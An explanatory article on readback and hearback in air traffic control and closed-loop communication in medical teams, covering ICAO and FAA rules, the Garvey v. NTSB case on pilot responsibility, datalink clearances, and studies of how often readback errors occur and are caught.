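# Readback, Hearback and Closed-Loop Communication: How They Catch Misunderstanding and Where They Fail

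## The steps of the loop and what each can catch

Readback and hearback are the two halves of a procedure for checking spoken instructions. In the readback, the receiver repeats the instruction, or its essential parts, to the giver. In the hearback, the giver listens to the repetition and compares it with what they meant. If the two differ, the giver corrects the receiver and the exchange starts again. Pilots and air traffic controllers use this procedure on the radio. Medical teams, the armed forces and the nuclear industry use similar procedures, usually called closed-loop communication.

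Air traffic control shows why such a check is useful. A controller keeps aircraft apart by giving each one a series of clearances, which are authorisations or instructions to fly at a certain height, turn to a certain heading or use a certain runway. Most clearances contain numbers, and the controller speaks them over a frequency that many aircraft share. The controller and the crew cannot see each other's faces. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2008), writing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describe all of this voice traffic as depending on a "readback-hearback loop".

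"Hearback" is a newer word than "readback". In *Human Factors in Aviation Operations*, Monan (1988) traced its first use, as far as he knew, to the monthly bulletin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary incident reports from American pilots and controllers. Monan, a former airline captain, reviewed 417 of these incidents in which the numbers in a clearance were miscommunicated.

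### A descent with one wrong digit

Monan begins with an exchange that has already failed. A controller asks a flight where it is going, because its assigned altitude was 10,000 feet. The pilot answers that the crew understood 11,000 and read back 11,000. The controller orders an immediate right turn and descent because another aircraft is straight ahead at 11,000. The steps that lead to such a moment are roughly these.

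The controller says "descend and maintain one zero thousand", the radio phrasing for 10,000 feet, and the pilot hears "one one thousand". The controller doesn't yet know what the pilot heard, and the pilot has no reason to doubt the number. The two differ by 1,000 feet, but neither person could discover this alone, however careful they were, because each knows only one of the two altitudes.

The pilot then reads the clearance back: "descending to one one thousand, ABC". The pilot learns nothing new from this, but the controller now has both numbers and can compare them. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998), an analysis of 386 reports to the same system, notes that the controller can check both that the pilot heard the clearance correctly and that the clearance was the one the controller meant to give. The call sign at the end shows which aircraft has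 accepted the clearance, which matters when two flights with similar call signs share the frequency.

In the hearback, the controller must compare the reply with the clearance, not just register that the pilot replied. Cardosi and colleagues advise checking the reply against the flight strip, the slip on which a controller notes what each aircraft has permission to do. A controller who notices a difference says something like "negative, one zero thousand". The pilot can mishear this correction as easily as the original instruction, so the pilot reads it back too. The controller has no evidence that they both have 10,000 in mind until this second readback.

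The controller may instead say nothing. The procedure is weak here because silence also usually follows a correct readback, so a pilot who hears nothing cannot tell whether the controller has checked the readback and found it right or has already turned to another aircraft. Monan found that crews almost always took silence as approval. "No challenge from controller, so we climbed" is typical of the accounts he quotes. After a missed hearback, the controller still means 10,000 and the crew still means 11,000, but the crew is now surer of its number because it believes the controller has checked it.

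Pilots who take a controller's silence as confirmation can discount other evidence. One crew in Monan's collection read back a descent to 7,000 feet, heard no objection and started down, then had to level off at 11,000 to clear the mountains. The captain questioned the controller only after that, and the controller said the clearance had been to 12,000. Monan remarks that such trust is out of character for pilots, whose training tends to make them suspicious of anyone outside the cockpit.

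The Flight Safety Foundation cites a far worse case, in which a light aeroplane and a helicopter collided over the Hudson River on 8 August 2009, killing nine people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, named several probable causes, including a controller's non-work telephone conversation. The conversation distracted him from his duties, and he did not correct the aeroplane pilot's wrong readback of a radio frequency.

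If the hearback fails, the controller may still see on radar that the aircraft is going to the wrong altitude. The official manual for American pilots acknowledged in the 1980s that a busy controller might have to rely on radar or on looking out of the tower window. Monan objects that a spoken correction reaches the pilot before the aircraft deviates, while radar can reveal the mistake only after the aircraft has deviated and the controller has to deal with the traffic it has flown towards.

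### Slips that begin elsewhere

Sometimes the pilot hears correctly but the controller has given the wrong clearance. Cardosi and colleagues call it a Type II hearback error when the pilot reads back such a clearance correctly and the controller doesn't notice that it was wrong. In one of the controller reports they studied, a controller gave an aircraft an initial heading of 200 degrees instead of 050, and the pilot read back 200. To catch the error, the controller has to compare the readback with the clearance they meant to give, because it will match the words they actually spoke.

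Sometimes the crew gives no readback. In another of their cases, a first officer asked to fly straight to a navigation beacon. The controller answered "unable", meaning no. The other pilot heard "when able", meaning yes, as soon as you can. The first officer replied with only the flight number. That reply fit either meaning, so the controller could not have discovered the mistake from it. "Roger" also doesn't show what the pilot understood. Monan counted 46 incidents in which crews answered with "Roger", "okay" or the like and then deviated from the clearance.

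In 71 of Monan's 417 incidents, the crew heard the right numbers, read them back correctly, and then flew something else. Most of these incidents (46) came from misuse of the altitude alerter, the cockpit device on which a crew sets its assigned height, and the rest came mainly from forgetting. Hearback could not have caught any of these errors, because they happened after a correct readback.

These counts show where the exchange can fail but not how often it does, because people mostly report errors that had consequences. Cardosi and colleagues point out that controllers correct most errors immediately and nobody reports them.

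### A drug order, and the report that follows it

Hospital teams have adopted the same exchange. StatPearls, an online medical reference work, traces closed-loop communication to military radio and divides it into three steps. The sender gives the message, addressing the receiver by name where possible. The receiver confirms it aloud, asking for clarification if needed. The sender then verifies that the receiver has understood it correctly. Staff in nuclear plants and electricity grid control rooms call this sequence three-part communication.

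Suppose the leader of a team treating a cardiac arrest says, "Anna, one milligram of adrenaline, intravenously." Until Anna speaks, the leader does not know whether she heard the order or realised that it was for her. She answers, "One milligram of adrenaline, intravenously," and the leader knows that the drug, dose and route have reached the right person. If she had said ten milligrams, the leader could have corrected her before she gave the drug. The leader says "correct", which tells Anna that she heard the order correctly.

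So far the exchange matches the one on the radio, with the name used in place of the call sign. But the leader still does not know whether the patient has had the drug. Anna may be looking for a syringe, or someone may have called her away to help with the airway. A controller can watch an aircraft descend on radar, but a dose of adrenaline leaves no sign that the leader can see from the end of the bed. So Anna also needs to say when she has given the drug, "one milligram of adrenaline given". Some definitions of closed-loop communication include this step. StatPearls lists only three steps and classes such announcements as call-outs, which are information or orders spoken aloud to the whole team.

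The report of completion covers the gap between a correct readback and the action, which is where Monan's 71 crews went wrong. The leader can learn from the report that a task has been done, and if no report comes, that somebody may have forgotten it. But Anna reports what she believes she gave, so if she drew up the drug from the wrong ampoule, her report will still sound correct.

### Four things on which two people can differ

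In all these cases the check works on what the receiver says, but the receiver may have misunderstood something that the repeated words do not contain. When judging readbacks, it helps to separate four things on which two people can differ: the words, what the words refer to, what is to be done, and why. This division is informal, not a standard scheme.

A readback works best when the receiver hears different words from the ones the sender said, as when 10,000 and 11,000 are confused, because the receiver then repeats the error.

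People can agree on the words and still understand them differently. Cardosi and colleagues give the example of a controller with more than 17 aircraft on the frequency who told one of them to turn left to heading 270, a compass direction. The pilot answered that he was "leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought the aircraft was turning from a heading of 310. The pilot meant flight levels, which give height in hundreds of feet, and he descended from 31,000 feet towards 27,000, too close to other traffic. Every digit in the readback was right, but the pilot had not said whether the numbers were headings or heights. Cardosi and colleagues propose that pilots include this in the readback. Had this pilot said "descending to flight level 270", the controller could have heard the misunderstanding. Fuller phraseology can thus help the hearback catch a difference in meaning, provided that whoever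 designed the phraseology foresaw the confusion.

The controller and pilot may also have the same altitude in mind but differ over what the pilot is to do about it. One of Monan's pilots observed that crews are prone to mistake an advisory about traffic at some altitude for a clearance to that altitude. If the crew replies with only the number, the controller can't tell that they have misunderstood. If they also say that they are descending, the controller can notice the mistake and correct it.

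The reason for an instruction is the hardest part to recover from a readback, since pilots seldom repeat it. In the heading case, the controller gave a reason ("vector for traffic", a turn to keep clear of another aircraft), but the pilot's reply left it out. Reasons matter because people use them to judge whether an instruction makes sense. Another pilot in Monan's study accepted a height below the minimum safe altitude, the lowest that guarantees clearance from the ground in that area. He casually assumed that the controller, who was guiding him by radar, was steering him around the high terrain, though nobody had told him so. That assumption explained away the low altitude, which should have made him question the clearance. He counted himself lucky that the clouds broke.

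The closest published scheme to this division is the "ladder" of joint actions in psychologist Herbert Clark's *Using Language* (1996). Clark and Krych restate its four levels in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (2004). The listener must attend to the speaker's voice, identify the words, understand what the speaker means by them, and consider what the speaker is proposing. In their example, a man asks a woman whether she was there when they put up the new signs. She catches the phrase but has to ask which new signs he means. He explains that he means some little notice boards, and she answers no.

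The two schemes do not match exactly. A difference in the words belongs to Clark's level of identifying them. Differences over reference and over the action both belong to the level of understanding what the speaker means, but the radio examples are a reason to keep them separate, because different additions to the readback expose them. None of the four kinds of difference corresponds to Clark's top level, at which the listener decides whether to take up the proposal. A pilot who understands a clearance may still refuse it. Clark's ladder has no separate level for the reason behind an instruction.

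### Common ground

Two other terms from the same research describe what the loop is for. Clark's book chapter *Common Ground* defines common ground as the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions, which is roughly what both know and know that they share. Grounding is the work of adding to it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding as a joint effort in which speaker and listener both try to reach the belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. How much understanding is enough depends on what is at stake. Friends gossiping can let a half-heard name go by, but someone taking down a telephone number has to check a half-heard digit.

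People commonly repeat exact content, such as numbers, when they hear it. In a set of British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Clark and Brennan find that people offer a different description or point when they need to settle which person or object somebody is talking about. A readback, like repeating a telephone number, is a good way to confirm that both people have the same digits, but it is not enough to confirm that they agree on what the digits stand for.

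Clark also shows how two people can believe they have common ground when they have none. He imagines looking at a shell on a beach with his son. He assumes they both think it is a snail shell, while his son assumes they both think it is a conch. Neither notices the misunderstanding until Clark later mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?" A controller and a crew are in the same position after a wrong readback that nobody corrects, and they find out in much the same way, when the controller asks the crew where they are going.

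## What must be read back on the radio, and who answers for an error

Every readback takes time on a frequency that other crews are waiting to use, so aviation authorities have had to decide which parts of a clearance a pilot must repeat. The international and American rules differ. Authorities have also had to decide who is at fault when a pilot repeats a clearance incorrectly and the controller doesn't correct it. Two American agencies disagreed about that for much of the 1990s, until a federal court settled the matter.

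### The international rule

Flight crews must read back the safety-related parts of their air traffic control (ATC) clearances, and drivers on runways and taxiways must do the same with their instructions. Controllers must listen for discrepancies and correct them. These requirements come from paragraph 3.7.3 of Annex 11 to the founding convention of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. Pakistan summarised the paragraph for a regional meeting in ICAO's *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025).

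ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2016), better known as Doc 4444, lists what a crew must always read back. The list includes the route clearance and any clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, cross, taxi on, backtrack on or hold short of (stop before) a runway. It also includes the runway in use, altimeter settings, levels, headings, speeds and the transponder code by which radar identifies the aircraft. The last item is the transition level, at which a descending crew switches its altimeters from a standard pressure setting to the local one. The crew must read this back even if it came from a recorded broadcast rather than a controller.

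Most of these items are numbers or runway instructions, in which one misheard word can put an aircraft in another's path. For anything else, the crew may read the instruction back or acknowledge it in a way that clearly shows they have understood it and will comply. ICAO also prescribes "flight level" before a height measured from the standard pressure setting, and "feet" or "metres" after a height measured from a local one. That wording would have exposed the confusion over "leaving 310 for 270".

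Under Doc 4444 the controller must correct any discrepancy at once but need not confirm a correct readback, which is why silence is ambiguous.

ICAO's auditors ask each country whether it makes sure that its pilots and controllers comply with the readback rules. Pakistan's inspectors check this by listening to randomly selected recordings of radio traffic. For each item in the clearance, they note on a checklist whether the pilot read it back, whether the readback revealed a discrepancy and what the controller did about it. Observers also have to watch whether the controller compares the readback with the flight strip, which can't be heard on a recording.

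### Six replies to one clearance

Suppose a controller transmits, "Heron 412, turn left heading two four zero, descend and maintain six thousand, altimeter two niner eight four." The altimeter setting is the local air pressure, which the crew enters so that the altimeter shows the right altitude. The crew could answer in any of these ways.

| Reply | What the controller can learn from it |
|---|---|
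| "Left heading two four zero, descending six thousand, altimeter two niner eight four, Heron 412" | Heron 412 has all three numbers right |
| "Left heading two four zero, altimeter two niner eight four, Heron 412" | The heading and pressure are right; the crew may or may not have the altitude |
| "Left heading two four zero, descending five thousand, altimeter two niner eight four, Heron 412" | The crew has the wrong altitude |
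| "Wilco, Heron 412" | The crew thinks it has understood and intends to comply |
| "Roger, Heron 412" | The crew has received a transmission |
| "Heron 412" | Somebody on that flight has answered |

The wrong readback has the same form as the full one, and two of its three numbers are correct, so a controller who listens only for the familiar pattern will accept it.

The partial readback contains no error, so the controller has to notice that something is missing and ask for it. The pilot may have heard the altitude and left it out, or may not have heard it.

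"Wilco", short for "will comply", means in standard phraseology that the pilot has received the message, understands it and will carry it out. "Roger" means only that the pilot has received the whole of the last transmission, so it does not meet ICAO's requirement that an acknowledgement show understanding and an intention to comply. "Wilco" meets that requirement, but it repeats no numbers, so the controller cannot tell from it whether the pilot heard "five thousand" or "six thousand".

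If a pilot reads back all three numbers correctly but omits the call sign, the controller knows that someone received the clearance but can't be sure it was the right flight.

### What is compulsory in the United States

Section 91.123 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, requires pilots to follow clearances but does not require them to read anything back. A pilot may deviate from a clearance only if the controller amends it, an emergency arises or the aircraft's collision-avoidance system orders a manoeuvre. A pilot who is uncertain about a clearance must immediately ask for clarification.

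The FAA's *Radio and Interphone Communications*, a section of the order that American controllers work under, places the duties concerning readback on the controller, who must make sure that pilots acknowledge every clearance and instruction. If a pilot reads items back, the controller must make sure that they are correct and that the pilot has included a call sign. The controller must always obtain a readback of an instruction to hold short of a runway.

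Pilots get their guidance from the FAA's Aeronautical Information Manual, which is advisory. According to *Pilot Acknowledgment/Read Back*, a note that accompanies the controllers' rule, the manual says pilots "should read back the 'numbers'". A training handout, *VFR Pattern ATC Readbacks*, identifies three main categories in the manual: altitudes, vectors (headings that a controller assigns) and runway assignments. ICAO's compulsory list also includes routes, speeds, altimeter settings and transponder codes.

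If Heron 412 answers only "wilco", the crew has failed in its duty under ICAO's rule because it has not repeated the level, heading or altimeter setting. In the United States, the pilot has broken no readback regulation and the controller has received the acknowledgement the order requires, though the controller may still ask for the numbers. Ignoring the manual's recommendations can still have consequences for US pilots, because such failures have come up in actions against pilots' certificates, according to *Hear Back, Read Back*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb.

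The FAA does not require full readbacks everywhere because it holds that they help when the radio is quiet but can do harm when it is busy, by keeping other people off the frequency. It also lets controllers say a number in two forms so that it is harder to mishear. After saying "one zero thousand", a controller may restate it as "ten thousand". A crew would then have to mishear both forms, as "one one thousand" and "eleven thousand", to mistake 10,000 feet for 11,000.

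### A readback that nobody heard

The FAA can bring a case against a pilot who deviates from a clearance. The pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which then acts as a judge rather than an accident investigator. In the 1990s the two agencies disagreed about whether pilots were responsible when they misheard a clearance and read their mistake back.

The Board's decisions were inconsistent. In *Frohmuth*, in 1993, it excused two pilots because a controller had not clearly separated his instructions to two aircraft with similar call signs. It added that the crew's full readback had made the controller responsible for correcting the error. In *Atkins*, in February 1994, it went further and excused mistakes that began with the pilot, provided that the pilot then did something that would have exposed the mistake if the controller had done his part. In March, in *Swafford*,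 it upheld violations against the pilots and treated the controller's failure to correct the readback only as a reason for a lighter penalty. In April, in *Rolund*, it excused a pilot who had missed an altitude and read back only another part of the clearance, because the controller should have asked about the missing part.

The dispute reached a federal appeals court in the case of Richard Merrell, a Northwest Airlines captain. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Garvey v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999) gives the facts. On 19 June 1994 Merrell took off in the crowded airspace around Los Angeles with a clearance to 17,000 feet, which he read back correctly. About a minute later the controller cleared an American Airlines flight to 23,000 feet. Merrell thought the clearance was for him and read it back at the same moment as the American Airlines pilot.

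The radio frequency could carry only one transmission at a time. When two overlap, a controller can usually hear a loud buzz or a fragment of the blocked message. This time the overlap seems to have been exact, and the controller heard only the American crew's correct reply. Merrell climbed towards 23,000 feet, believing the controller had heard him and raised no objection. The controller noticed the deviation and ordered him back, but by then he had reached 18,200 feet and lost the required separation from other traffic.

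Merrell had sent in a timely incident report, so the FAA waived any penalty, but it still wanted a finding that he had broken the rules. A judge at the Board agreed with the FAA in 1996, and the full Board reversed that decision the following year.

The Board reasoned that people sometimes mishear without being careless and that no penalty can prevent this, but that pilots can follow the procedures that bring such mistakes to light. Merrell had made a full readback, and the controller missed his error only because the transmission was blocked. Merrell added that controllers have a duty to correct wrong readbacks, so pilots are entitled to take silence as agreement.

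The FAA argued that this would let any pilot escape responsibility by claiming to have misheard. It presumes that a pilot who deviates from a clear instruction wasn't paying attention, unless there is an explanation such as a radio failure or a confusing transmission from the controller.

While the case was before the court, the FAA published this position in *Pilot Responsibility for Compliance With Air Traffic Control Clearances and Instructions* (1999), an interpretive rule, which explains existing regulations without adding to them. It places responsibility on whoever was the "initiating or principal cause" of the misunderstanding. If a controller's ambiguous words reasonably mislead a pilot, the pilot is excused. If the pilot mishears a clear instruction, reading the error back doesn't transfer responsibility to the controller. The FAA called readbacks a "redundancy", an extra check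 on an exchange the pilot should already have got right. When a controller reasonably should have corrected a readback and didn't, the agency may reduce the penalty, but the violation stands.

In September 1999 the court ruled for the FAA. It compared Merrell to a driver who runs a red light. Such a driver may have a defence if the brakes failed, but not if he didn't see the light. After listening to the tape, Merrell had conceded that the instruction was clear and that he had misheard it. The judges called the FAA's policy "harsh" but not unreasonable.

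They also rejected Merrell's argument about silence. A pilot who asks for clarification must get an answer and has to keep asking until one comes. A correct readback needs no answer, so silence after a readback doesn't show that the controller received it, let alone checked it. Merrell's own flight illustrated this. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the duty to ask applies to a pilot who is uncertain, and a pilot who has misheard a number usually feels sure of it. Merrell never claimed to have been in doubt, so the readback was the only procedure likely to reveal his mistake before he climbed.

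Under the statute as it then stood, the Board had to accept any reasonable reading the FAA gave of its own regulations, so the court did not decide which policy would prevent more errors. The judges added that they couldn't call the Board's view unreasonable either. Merrell's case was also a weak one for the pilots' side because his controller never had the chance to correct the readback, as controllers generally had in the earlier decisions he relied on.

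In January 2000 the NTSB (2000) vacated its two decisions in Merrell's favour. Its vice chairman concurred "reluctantly", fearing that the result would reduce communication between pilots and controllers and make flying less safe. He cited no evidence, and Merrell had told the court that pilots would keep reading back clearances whatever it decided.

Pilots' organisations objected to the interpretive rule on wider grounds. The AOPA, which represents private pilots and aircraft owners, complained in its *Letter to FAA Administrator Garvey regarding responsibility for compliance with ATC clearances* that the FAA was absolving itself of any responsibility for detecting errors. The FAA both employed the controllers and prosecuted the pilots, which explains some of the anger. But the complaint overstates the rule's effect, because controllers still had to correct wrong readbacks. The ALPA, the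 airline pilots' union, pointed out in its *Air Safety Link* that hardly any pilots had known of the interpretation, although the FAA traced it back to 1955.

AVweb's *The Pilot's Lounge #9* called the approach a form of strict liability and predicted that it would set pilots and controllers against each other and push pilots into disruptive ways of protecting themselves. One such way might be to ask for confirmation of every readback, since pilots couldn't rely on silence as confirmation. That would fill the frequency with traffic that the FAA wants to keep off it.

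### Clearances that arrive as text

Merrell would not have made his mistake if the controller had sent the American flight's clearance as a text message, because only that flight would have received it. Controllers in a growing number of places can send such messages through controller-pilot datalink communications. The controller selects a standard message, which appears on a screen in the cockpit. The crew replies by selecting a standard response: WILCO to accept a clearance, UNABLE to refuse it or STANDBY to ask for time. ICAO doesn't require crews to read these messages back by voice unless the local authority decides otherwise.

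Researchers at a US transport department laboratory assessed the likely gains from datalink before the FAA introduced it at its Kansas City centre, which handles flights between airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of voice traffic from June 2016. Other transmissions overlapped or blocked almost 2% of the messages. Changes of radio frequency and altitude made up 46% of what controllers transmitted, and datalink could carry both.

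Lennertz and colleagues describe information sent by datalink as immune to readback and hearback errors. An unfamiliar accent, fast speech or an overlapping transmission can't obscure a written number. The crew doesn't have to remember the clearance, because the message stays available on the flight deck. In some aircraft the crew can load it into the aircraft's systems with a button or two instead of typing it in.

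Other errors are still possible. A controller can send a clearance by accident, put the wrong value in it or address it to the wrong aircraft, and the crew can misread it. Some equipment loads a new radio frequency ready for use, which prevents misdialling, but the crew can still forget to switch to it.

The reply gives the controller less help with these errors than a spoken readback would. Suppose a controller means to clear an aircraft to flight level 240 but selects 260. By voice, the pilot would repeat "two six zero", and the controller might notice the slip. By datalink, the reply is WILCO, which looks the same whichever level the message contained. To find the mistake, the controller has to reread the message or notice the aircraft climbing too high.

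A misreading stays hidden in the same way. If the message gives the right level, 240, and the pilot reads it as 260, the reply is again WILCO. The controller knows that the right text reached the cockpit and that the crew accepted it, but has no evidence of how the crew read it. A local authority that wants that evidence can use ICAO's exception and require a voice readback, though this uses some of the radio time that datalink saves.

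## How often readbacks are wrong and how often the error is caught

Incident reports leave out most of the errors that controllers correct, so researchers who want to know how often readbacks are wrong have to listen to hours of ordinary radio traffic. They note what the controller said, what the pilot repeated and whether the controller corrected any mistake. American researchers have done this several times since the early 1990s, using tapes from airport towers, from the approach control units that guide aircraft in and out of the airspace around airports, and from the en route centres that handle flights in between.

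The tapes give two figures. The readback error rate is the share of clearances that pilots read back wrongly, and the catch rate is the share of those wrong readbacks that controllers correct.

### Three misses in 47 hours

Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, used 47 hours of tape from eight en route centres. Each centre supplied six separate hours, except one that lost an hour to a faulty tape. The centres considered about half of the hours busy and the rest moderately busy. Cardosi left out the quietest times, such as the middle of the night. Three pilots and a former controller went through the recordings.

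Cardosi's study covered 3,576 clearances, of which pilots read back 71% in full and another 12% in part. It found 27 readback errors, or about one in 130 clearances (0.76%). Controllers corrected 24 of them (89%). The error total may be off by one or two, because the breakdowns add up to 26 by message length and 25 by type of information.

One of the three misses concerned a change of radio frequency. In another, the controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, and the pilot read back "out of two zero zero for two thousand". The controller's next transmission gave the local altimeter setting but did not correct the altitude. In the third, the clearance contained several numbers, including a speed of 200 knots and an altimeter setting of 29.97, and the pilot read back 300 knots and 29.77. The controller corrected the altimeter setting but not the speed, so a controller can miss an error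 even while listening to the readback.

Cardosi counted mismatched call signs separately. In 29 exchanges the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and the two sides resolved only 39% of these discrepancies. One pilot checked in as flight 360 and then said the number was 362. The controller went back to 360, and each kept using their own number until the aircraft changed frequency.

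The 39% isn't comparable with the 89% catch rate. Cardosi found no evidence in any of the 29 exchanges that a different aircraft had answered, and none led to a serious problem. Controllers can also recognise a pilot by voice, or by where the aircraft is and what the pilot says. But a controller who is used to letting a wrong call sign pass is less likely to notice when another aircraft has taken the clearance.

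Pilots also asked controllers to repeat all or part of a message 51 times, nearly twice as often as they read something back incorrectly. Cardosi regards each request as an error averted, but the catch rate leaves these requests out because it covers only incorrect readbacks.

### Approach control and towers

Controllers elsewhere caught a smaller share of the errors. Cardosi reports that Morrow, Lee and Rodvold analysed 42 hours of approach control traffic and found errors in less than 1% of readbacks. The controllers repaired only half of those errors.

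Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996) covered approach control in a larger study, *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, which used 48 hours of communications from eight facilities. They found 81 readback errors in 9,409 clearances, or 0.86%, close to the en route figure. But controllers left 32 of the 81 errors uncorrected, so the catch rate was only 60%.

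The catch rate varied with the type of error. Controllers corrected 11 of 14 wrong altitudes and 16 of 21 wrong frequencies, but only 5 of 10 wrong speeds and 13 of 29 wrong headings. (The study's text gives 55% as the share of heading errors corrected, but by its counts that is the share missed.) In one missed case, the controller assigned a heading of 310 and a speed of 210 knots, and the pilot read back a heading of 210 and a speed of 310.

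*An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) applied much the same method to 48 hours of traffic at ten airport towers. Pilots made 19 readback errors in 8,444 messages, and controllers caught 12 of them (63%). The error rate, 0.2% of messages, was much lower than at the other facilities, partly because tower pilots read back less. They answered 34% of the messages with only "roger" or its equivalent, or with a click of the microphone button, which can't contain a readback error. Among the messages that pilots read back in full or in part, the error rate was about 0.35%, still lower than the roughly 1% in approach control.

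Lennertz and colleagues made the most recent of these counts from their ten hours of Kansas City traffic. Pilots read back nine of 1,169 clearances and instructions wrongly (0.77%), and controllers left two of the errors uncorrected. Eight of the nine errors were wrong radio frequencies. Lennertz and colleagues call the error rate "practically identical" to the 0.76% from 1993. The catch rate of 78% is lower than the earlier 89%, but with only nine errors, one more correction would have raised it to 89%.

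### Six per cent wrong and 92% uncorrected

One published pair of figures is far out of line with these. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper from MITRE, a research organisation that works for the FAA, reviews the earlier counts. After Cardosi's results, it cites a more recent study of approach control in which pilots read back 6% of clearances wrongly and controllers failed to correct 92% of the errors. If those figures are right, controllers would catch only about one wrong readback in twelve.

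Chen and colleagues attribute these figures to a study of en route traffic, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route*. They may have meant to cite the same team's earlier study of approach control, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, which fits the description better and has nearly the same title. Neither report's summary includes the 6% or the 92%, and the en route summary has quite different figures. Both numbers should count as unconfirmed until someone matches them to a table in one of the two reports.

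The method that Prinzo and colleagues used could explain such figures. They analysed 12,148 controller messages from 52 hours of approach control recordings, made between October 2003 and February 2004 at five of the busiest American facilities. Cardosi counted an error when the pilot read back a number, direction or place that differed from what the controller had said. Prinzo and colleagues classified errors with a detailed guide that also covers words the pilot left out or replaced.

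If a controller says "turn left heading two one zero" and the pilot answers "two one zero", the guide lists an error of omission, because the pilot has dropped the words that go with the number. If a controller says "climb and maintain one two thousand" and the pilot answers "up to twelve thousand", the guide lists an error of substitution. Cardosi's analysts would have had no reason to count the second reply as an error, since the altitude is right and the pilot is clearly climbing to it.

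A controller has no reason to correct a readback that departs harmlessly from the standard wording. But an analyst who records it as an error must also record the controller's silence as a failure to correct it. Each such readback therefore raises the error rate and lowers the catch rate, although nobody has misunderstood anything. This could explain much of the 92%, and Chen and colleagues say that differences in method may be responsible.

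The error rate in the en route report depends heavily on how an error is defined. Prinzo and colleagues analysed 51 hours of recordings made at five centres between March and August 2006, and classed about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty. Nearly all of these were omissions, which occurred in 67.4% of responses. Another 4.0% of responses contained what they called readback errors, in which the pilot substituted or transposed something.

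The figure comparable to Cardosi's 0.76% is that 4.0%, which is still about five times as high. Some of the gap may come from slang, since Prinzo and colleagues counted replies such as "nineteen zip" for the frequency 119.0 as readback errors. They also asked for periods with heavy international traffic, while Cardosi's tapes mixed busy and moderately busy hours. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Scoring the same tapes by both methods would show how much of it comes from the scoring, but nobody seems to have done this.

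The studies are vague about corrections too. In the tower study, a pilot confused a heading with a runway number, and the controller let the readback pass. Cardosi treated this as a missed readback error, although the controller later corrected the aircraft's course. An analyst listening to a tape also can't tell whether a controller who said nothing noticed an error. Prinzo and colleagues point out that controllers also have a radar display showing each aircraft's altitude, speed and track. A controller could hear an error, decide that it doesn't matter and watch the aircraft comply without saying anything. Catch rates from tapes may therefore understate how often controllers notice errors.

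### Uncaught errors in 10,000 clearances

To see what these rates mean in practice, they have to be combined:

uncaught errors = clearances × readback error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With Cardosi's en route figures, 10,000 clearances produce about 76 wrong readbacks (10,000 × 0.0076). Controllers miss 11% of them, which leaves about 8 uncaught. The table applies the formula to each study that gives complete counts, and to the disputed figures.

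| Study | Clearances or messages | Wrong readbacks | Not corrected | Wrong per 10,000 | Uncaught per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route | 3,576 | 27 | 3 | 76 | 8 |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route | 1,169 | 9 | 2 | 77 | 17 |
| Cardosi and colleagues, approach | 9,409 | 81 | 32 | 86 | 34 |
| Cardosi, tower | 8,444 | 19 | 7 | 23 | 8 |
| Figures cited by Chen and colleagues | | | | 600 | 552 |

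Morrow, Lee and Rodvold found that under 1% of readbacks were wrong and that about half of those errors were repaired. That would mean fewer than about 50 uncaught errors per 10,000 readbacks, which is compatible with the 34 in the larger approach control study. The figures Chen and colleagues cite would mean more than sixty times as many uncaught errors as Cardosi's en route tapes suggest.

Pilots made errors at similar rates en route and in approach control, but approach controllers missed about four times as many, almost entirely because they caught a smaller share. The tower and 1993 en route figures are both 8 uncaught errors, but tower pilots made fewer errors that a controller could hear, and tower controllers caught a smaller share of them.

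The numbers in the last column are very uncertain because they rest on so few misses. Cardosi's controllers missed 3 errors out of 27, or 11%. If the 27 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed would run from about 2% to 29%. With 76 wrong readbacks, the number of uncaught errors could be anywhere from 2 to 22. For Lennertz and colleagues' 2 out of 9, the interval runs from about 3% to 60%, so we can't tell from it whether controllers had become worse at hearback since 1993. The approach control study has the narrowest interval, from about 29% to 51%.

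Even these intervals are too narrow because they treat the errors as independent. Errors on the same tape share a controller, a frequency and a level of traffic, and a few hours of inattention could change the result. Cardosi says that both the en route and the tower studies found too few errors to help explain why controllers miss them.

The difference between en route and approach control is nevertheless probably real. Controllers missed 5 of 36 readback errors (14%) in the two en route studies combined, compared with 40% in approach control. Part of the gap comes from heading errors, which approach controllers missed most often and which were rare on the en route tapes. Without the heading errors, approach controllers still missed 16 of 52 (31%). Workload, message length and what controllers expect to hear may all contribute.

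### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts an error only if the pilot says something wrong, so it misses misunderstandings of instructions that pilots never read back. This matters most at towers, where pilots answered about 3,400 of every 10,000 messages with only an acknowledgement or a click. If those pilots had misheard as often as the ones who did read back, about 12 of them would have had the wrong information and no controller could have known, which is more than the 8 uncaught errors in the table. The true number is probably smaller, because pilots mostly gave such replies to short messages, which contain less to mishear.

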